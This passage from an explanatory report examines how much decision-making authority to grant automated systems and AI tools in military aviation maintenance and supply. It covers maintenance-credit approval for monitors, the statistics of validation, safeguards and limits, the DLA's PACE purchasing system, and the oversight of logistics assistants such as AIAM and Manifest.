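Requiring planners to approve each order works much like letting them veto orders when they have time to read every one. But suppose the software proposes 200 orders a day and planners can check only 50. The other 150 would wait if each order needed approval, but would go out unread if planners had only a veto. A veto therefore gives the least protection during a surge, and it suits decisions where a delay does more harm than an occasional mistake.

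The right level depends on the decision, so one model may order filters by itself but only give advice about gearboxes.

| Decision | Harm if wrong | Can staff undo it? | Time available | Suitable level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder filters | Wasted money or a short delay | Usually, by cancelling the order or using the filters later | Days | Action without review, within limits |
| Move a scarce pump to another base | One squadron loses an aircraft without good reason | Only by shipping the pump back | Hours to days | Action after approval |
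| Postpone an inspection | Hidden damage, possibly a crash | Only until the part fails | Days to weeks | Advice, unless the monitor has maintenance credit |
| Ground an aircraft after a warning | A missed mission | Yes, after an inspection | Minutes | Immediate hold, with a person deciding on release |

Software can ground an aircraft automatically because a false alarm usually keeps it out of service for a few hours, but a person should still decide whether to clear it to fly again. Automatic grounding also needs a limit, because one error can affect every aircraft at once. In the earlier example of a desert base, heat alone could make a model flag every healthy pump, and an automatic rule would ground the whole squadron. A service could let the software ground two aircraft out of 20 before a commander has to decide about the rest. The commander also needs the power to release an aircraft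 when keeping it on the ground is more dangerous than flying it, for example during an attack on the base.

Decisions not to buy deserve more caution than decisions to buy. If software cancels an order for a gearbox with a one-year lead time and staff notice three months later, they can order another, but it will arrive at least three months late.

A part's price is a poor guide to the harm a mistaken order could cause. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Defense Logistics Agency's Purchases of Aviation Critical Safety Items* (2019) defines these items as parts and equipment whose failure could cause the loss of an aircraft or serious damage to it. A cheap bolt can belong to this category, so a rule that automates every order below $1,000 could include some of the parts that are most dangerous to get wrong.

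### How a monitor earns maintenance credit

Aviation has a long-established procedure for granting maintenance credit, the approval that lets a monitor replace an inspection or change a part-replacement interval. *Aeronautical Design Standard 79-A Handbook For Conditioned Based Maintenance Systems* (Cruce and Lewis, 2010) describes the US Army's method for helicopters at that time. The Army was revising the handbook again five years later (Maneice, 2015, *New standard aviation handbook up for review*). For civil operators, the main US guidance is *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (FAA, 2022), which the agency updated in December 2025.

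Engineers first list the credible ways a part can fail and ask what would happen if the monitor missed each one. The FAA first considers the criticality of the monitored system, and treats a system as critical by default if the monitor fulfils a regulatory requirement. The Army also considered how fast damage develops, and generally let an overhaul interval exceed a part's calculated fatigue life only if the monitor could reliably detect the fault and the part would not fail within two data downloads. For the S-92 bearing that failed four flight hours after its damage became detectable, this rule would have required a download at least every two hours instead of every five.

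The Army then required evidence that the monitor worked. Engineers had to show at least three correct detections of each credible type of failure, either by waiting for faults in service or by running deliberately damaged parts in "seeded fault" tests. They also generally had to take apart at least five components to check that the readings matched the metal's actual condition. The target was a 90% detection rate with 90% to 95% confidence.

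Three detections alone can't establish that rate, because a monitor that detects only 37% of faults would still catch three in a row 5% of the time. The Army's method also required a strong signal. A sample of three was enough only if the faulty readings differed from the normal average by at least three standard deviations. This approach is reasonable if the test faults resemble real ones. It would have been weak for the H225's planet gears if engineers had tested only gears with surface damage, because the crack that destroyed the gearbox grew mostly beneath the surface.

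A trial period follows. If mechanics overhauled a gearbox every 1,000 hours, for example, the Army would have let them extend the interval in steps, up to 2,000 hours, while engineers kept examining gearboxes whose readings exceeded the initial limits. The steps would have been more cautious for more critical parts. The gearbox could move to "on-condition" maintenance, which has no fixed overhaul interval, only after it met all the requirements.

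The checks continue after approval. The Army required a detailed investigation of every missed fault and further inspections before anyone extended the interval again. Under the FAA's guidance, an airline must state how it will use the data, and a certificated person must take responsibility for judging that an aircraft is fit to fly. If data are missing, technicians may have to do the task manually again. Monitoring also can't substitute for "required inspection items", which the FAA treats separately.

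None of this sets a universal standard of proof. SAE International's *Utilizing Integrated Vehicle Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit*, guidance from an engineering standards body, provides a checklist but leaves the applicant and the regulator to decide how much evidence is needed. SAE International reports in a related document that several engine and aircraft manufacturers have nevertheless received approval, including for longer inspection intervals.

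An operator can also add a monitor and keep every existing inspection. European helicopter rules have a route for this called "no hazard no credit". A commenter told EASA, the European regulator, that a required statement that such systems provide no safety benefit was false. The commenter has a point, since an extra monitor can catch a fault between inspections. But mechanics who trust the monitor may start inspecting less carefully, which would give it credit that nobody has approved.

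### Fifty-nine failures without a miss

Suppose a service wants to let a model replace an inspection if the model detects at least 95% of failures. If the true detection rate is exactly 95%, the chance of detecting *n* failures in a row is 0.95^n. This falls below 5% when *n* reaches 59, so 59 detections without a miss would show with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 95%. At four failures a year, the test would take nearly 15 years.

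| Detection rate to be shown | Failures needed without a miss | Time at four failures a year |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 3.5 years |
| 90% | 29 | 7 years |
| 95% | 59 | 15 years |
| 99% | 299 | 75 years |

A single miss raises the requirement from 59 failures to 93, about 23 years' worth. Good models will often miss one, since a model with a true detection rate of 98% has only a 30% chance of detecting all 59.

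Mechanics will remove most of the flagged parts before they fail, so engineers have to examine each part removed after a warning and count the warning as correct only if they find real damage. They also need a way to find damage the model missed, such as the scheduled inspections it is meant to replace. The service therefore has to continue those inspections throughout the test.

Pooling ten similar fleets would provide 40 failures a year and shorten the test to about 18 months, but the result would be an average across the fleets. If one fleet accounted for a tenth of the failures, the model could miss half of that fleet's failures and still catch 95% of failures overall by catching every one in the other nine.

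With a second safeguard, each can meet a lower standard. If two monitors each detect 80% of faults and their misses are unrelated, together they detect 96% (1 − 0.2²). Showing that each monitor detects 80% requires only 14 failures, and the same failures can test both. But the misses may well be related. In the H225 accident, the vibration sensors and the magnetic plugs missed the same crack.

Evidence comes much faster for routine supply. An office that places ten filter orders a day will place 59 within a week, although it can't judge the quantities until the filters have arrived and units have used them. The speed of this evidence is a better reason to automate filter orders first than general confidence in the software.

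### Retrained models

Maintenance credit suits a model that stays the same while engineers gather evidence. The Army expected engineers to correct an algorithm after a mistake, but it wanted further inspections to continue the validation before it allowed any longer interval. If a developer retrains a gearbox model every month and the fleet has four failures a year, most versions will be replaced before a failure tests them.

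The simplest solution is to freeze the version that was granted the credit. Developers can keep training newer versions, run them in the background and ask for approval once or twice a year. They should test each candidate on every fault in the archive and reject it if it misses any that the approved version caught.

However, a good result becomes less convincing when developers test repeatedly on the same archive. A model that detects only 74% of failures has about a one-in-20 chance of catching all ten failures in a test. If developers try 20 such versions and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 64%. Someone outside the development team should therefore keep a set of faults that the developers never see, but with only ten recorded faults, this leaves very few for training.

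Freezing a model also has a drawback in wartime, when the model may need new data quickly. A service could approve certain small updates in advance, such as a new average failure rate within a set range, and require fresh evidence for anything that changes which sensor readings the model uses. Frequent retraining is less of a problem for heavily used items such as filters and tyres, because a few weeks of orders can reveal a bad version.

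### Safeguards and their weaknesses

Shadow running lets a service compare the orders a model would have placed with what staff ordered and what units then requested. The trial has to last longer than the lead time. If pumps take six months to arrive, none ordered during a three-month trial would arrive before it ended. A shadow model also has no effect on the stock, so the trial can't show what would happen if the model bought early and left other bases short. A peacetime trial also can't show how the model would perform in wartime.

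Past surges can fill part of that gap. An evaluator could give a model the Army's records up to December 2002, along with the plans available at the time, and check how close its forecast came to the actual demand for Abrams track shoes in April 2003. Few surges are on record, which limits what this test can prove. Developers also know how those wars turned out, and may tune the model to reproduce the results.

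Limits on order value and quantity catch some gross errors. When a faulty parts list multiplied a forecast of Abrams shock absorber housings by nine, a limit of three times normal use would probably have stopped the order. But the limit has to be loose enough for real surges. Requests for Abrams track shoes in April 2003 were 2.1 times the forecast, so a limit of 1.5 times the forecast would have held up orders that units needed. A service also needs a limit on the total value of orders, since 100 orders of $9,000 each stay under a $10,000 limit per order but cost $900,000 together. It also needs a warning when orders for an important part suddenly fall, because a maximum doesn't catch an order that is too small.

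Software can raise an alarm and refer a case to a person when an input falls outside the range of the training data, such as 1,200 planned flying hours for a model trained on no more than 500. If the software checks 50 unrelated inputs and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day, there will be at least one false alarm on about 40% of days, and staff may stop paying attention. These alarms also miss changes that look ordinary, such as the rotted tyres on the low-mileage Humvees in Kuwait.

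Staff need a manual method to use when the model fails, and they need to practise it. At the DLA, for example, people handled about 6% of awards in fiscal 2025, or roughly 245,000, and would face about 16 times as many if the software stopped. Automated orders are generally simpler, so the workload would grow by less than that, but no office could handle the extra work. A realistic exercise would turn the software off for a day and have staff process only the most urgent orders, using a list prepared in advance.

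Finally, someone must have the authority to suspend the model and should know in advance what would justify it. One missed gearbox fault might be enough, while for filters it could take a month in which shortages double. Suspension takes longer to help with parts that have long lead times, because replacement orders still take months to arrive. The person responsible may also hesitate, because stopping the software immediately creates visible work, while the harm it prevents may never be seen.

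### Automated ordering at the Defense Logistics Agency

The DLA was automating purchases long before the current interest in AI. In 2004 it introduced the Procurement Automated Contract Evaluation (PACE) system, which invites quotes for an item, compares them and awards a contract. The DoD Inspector General's *Controls Governing the Procurement Automated Contract Evaluation System Need Improvement* (2012) examined its use from fiscal 2008 to 2010. PACE made 333,304 awards worth $1.5 billion with no human involvement between the invitation and the award. A 2006 agency guide stated that a "successful PACE item is never viewed by a buyer".

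The agency limited what the system could buy. The system could make awards of up to $3,000 after three days of quotes, and those of up to $100,000 generally after 14 days. It sent doubtful cases to a buyer, and people took part in 38% of all its awards.

The auditors found that checks on the finished awards were weak. The aviation supply centre picked awards to review mainly by value, and one monthly sample contained no PACE awards. At another centre, the auditors examined reviews covering 671 awards, only 27 of which came from PACE. A third centre reviewed PACE awards every month but compared unit prices without allowing for the quantity ordered. PACE applied the same percentage price margin to all its larger awards, a margin that came to $22,500 on a $90,000 order.

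Automation did not always make supply faster either. The agency sent its most urgent requests to emergency buyers but left 15,462 other high-priority requests in PACE because it doubted it had enough buyers to handle them. Contractors delivered these items an average of 76 days after the request. One unit asked for medical headlamps on 1 November 2007, and PACE awarded the contract 84 days later.

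The auditors and the agency also disagreed about responsibility. PACE attached a contracting officer's electronic signature to contracts the officer had never seen. The auditors considered this unlawful, because nobody can approve a contract without knowing about it. The agency replied that the officers understood the system's rules and had knowingly made it their agent. The law aside, approving rules instead of individual orders seems reasonable when the average order is small, and the awards of up to $3,000 averaged about $820. But it works only if someone regularly checks the resulting orders, and the auditors had found that the agency did not do this well.

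The agency agreed to include PACE awards in its monthly samples and to let the price margin vary with the size of the order. Its Automated Procurement Systems Internal Controls (APSIC) Program now standardises checks on the software's logic, contracting officers' training, completed awards and price trends. In 2024, an agency official told Federal News Network that the software still sent some awards to a person, for example when a supplier objected to a contract term.

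In Nextgov's *AI enhances Defense Logistics Agency’s end-to-end operations, CIO says* (2025), the agency's chief information officer, Adarryl Roberts, described reducing these exceptions as the next step. The agency was then placing about 10,000 automated orders a day. Exceptions can fall because the software has improved or because its rules have become looser, and only a sample of completed orders can show which. The daily total also overstates how independent many of the automated orders are. In fiscal 2025, about 90% of all orders were delivery orders that took less than a day, and delivery orders draw on existing contracts.

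These controls cover the supplier, the price and the paperwork, so an order can pass all of them and still be for the wrong number of parts. Roberts said the agency had focused on deterministic models, which give the same output for the same input. This makes errors easier to trace, but the faulty parts list for the Abrams housings would also have produced the same error every time.

*The Human-AI Advantage* (Chada, 2026), a video from the agency, says that AI can recommend but people provide the judgement in "every mission-critical decision". That is compatible with millions of automatic orders only if the agency can reliably tell which orders are critical.

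### Language-model assistants and decision engines

Newer tools answer questions in ordinary language or compare whole supply plans. The Army is piloting AI-Assisted Maintenance (AIAM), which lets soldiers ask how to repair equipment. *Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that AIAM covers 200 to 250 technical manuals and that about 4,000 users have given feedback. Early versions often invented answers. The developers then changed the system to find passages in the manuals and draw on them directly.

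This should reduce invented instructions, but the tool could still pick a real passage for the wrong version of a radio. The Army could measure how often the tool makes such errors by testing it on several hundred questions with known answers, written by experienced mechanics and including some that the manuals don't cover. For those, the tool should send the soldier to a specialist, which AIAM allows by video or chat.

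People still make the decisions that commit labour and parts. Soldiers record a fault in AIAM, supervisors review it and decide what level of repair it needs, and supply clerks order parts through the Army's existing logistics system. Keeping the ordering system separate is useful because a wrong answer can't become an order until a clerk acts on it. AIAM does not yet forecast failures, but its managers want it to. If it does, supervisors would review predictions about machines that still work, and those predictions would be much harder to check than a fault a soldier can point to.

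Marine Corps Forces, Pacific, is testing a "logistics decision engine" called Manifest, from the company Tagup. According to Defense One's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (2026), planners can now spend days searching several databases and building a spreadsheet to find out whether a deployed unit has what it needs. The command wants to see whether Manifest can combine the data within hours and compare possible plans by their effects on readiness, cost and risk. It has described Manifest as a tool to support planners' decisions, but has not said who would have to approve a plan before supplies move.

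Tagup says its software cut purchasing costs in Marine medical logistics by 25% and the amount of material handled by 30%, with no loss of readiness. To test that claim, an evaluator would need to compare shortages before and after the software was introduced, since buying less always saves money at first. Comparisons between plans also depend on the demand forecasts behind them. If those forecasts could easily be wrong by a third, readiness scores of 84% for one plan and 81% for another may not show which is better. Planners who build their own spreadsheets may notice when a base's report is missing, so software that replaces those spreadsheets needs to show them such gaps.

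Marine aviation has a more ambitious plan for an AI assistant called Agent Alfred. Ruggles and Carlson, who work on aviation AI and strategy at Marine Corps headquarters, describe it in *Forging Decision Dominance with an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Warfighting Teammate*. They expect it to start with office tasks such as drafting training plans and flight schedules, then help maintainers with failure predictions and parts, and later join in planning during exercises. At each stage it must "earn its quals" (qualifications).

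It makes sense for the assistant to start by drafting flight schedules, because Marines can read a schedule and correct it the same day. But success with schedules is no evidence that the assistant can predict a gearbox failure. The assistant should qualify for one task at a time, as Marines do, with a pass mark set before each test. Ruggles and Carlson do not propose any pass marks.

### Does review take too long in war?

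Ruggles and Carlson argue that fast decisions have become critical to winning wars, and Roberts cites competition with China and Russia as a reason to move quickly. If a planner has to approve every order, units may run short while the orders wait.

For most purchases, review adds very little to the delay. An hour spent checking an order for a pump that takes six months to arrive lengthens the wait by about 0.02%. Delay is a much stronger objection to review when the part is already in stock and a grounded aircraft needs it today.

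In such cases, a planner can compare the aircraft time lost to waiting with the time lost to a mistake. Suppose approval to move a pump takes four hours, during which one aircraft stays on the ground. Sending the pump to the wrong base would ground an aircraft for 72 hours. The review is worthwhile if it prevents a mistake in more than one case in 18 (4/72). If an officer with the right information can approve the move in 20 minutes, the review only needs to prevent a mistake in more than one case in 216. Speeding up approval may therefore be better than removing it.

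The larger burden of review is the staff time it takes. The best argument for automating low-risk orders first is that, like review by exception, it gives planners more time for decisions where their knowledge matters. That argument fails if the service responds by cutting the number of planners.

An order that is low-risk in peacetime may become riskier during a deployment. At the dusty site in an earlier example, filters failed two and a half times as often as usual, and a shortage could ground every aircraft that needed a replacement. A single mistake, such as a wrong estimate of flying hours, can also affect many small orders. The service should therefore review its list of automated items before each deployment and monitor the combined cost and shortages across those items.

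It can also decide in peacetime how the levels will change in war. If a base loses contact, for instance, software might send it filters and tyres at the last known rate for two weeks, unless a planner stops the shipment. Gearboxes would still need approval. The permission should expire automatically, so that someone has to review the results before renewing it.
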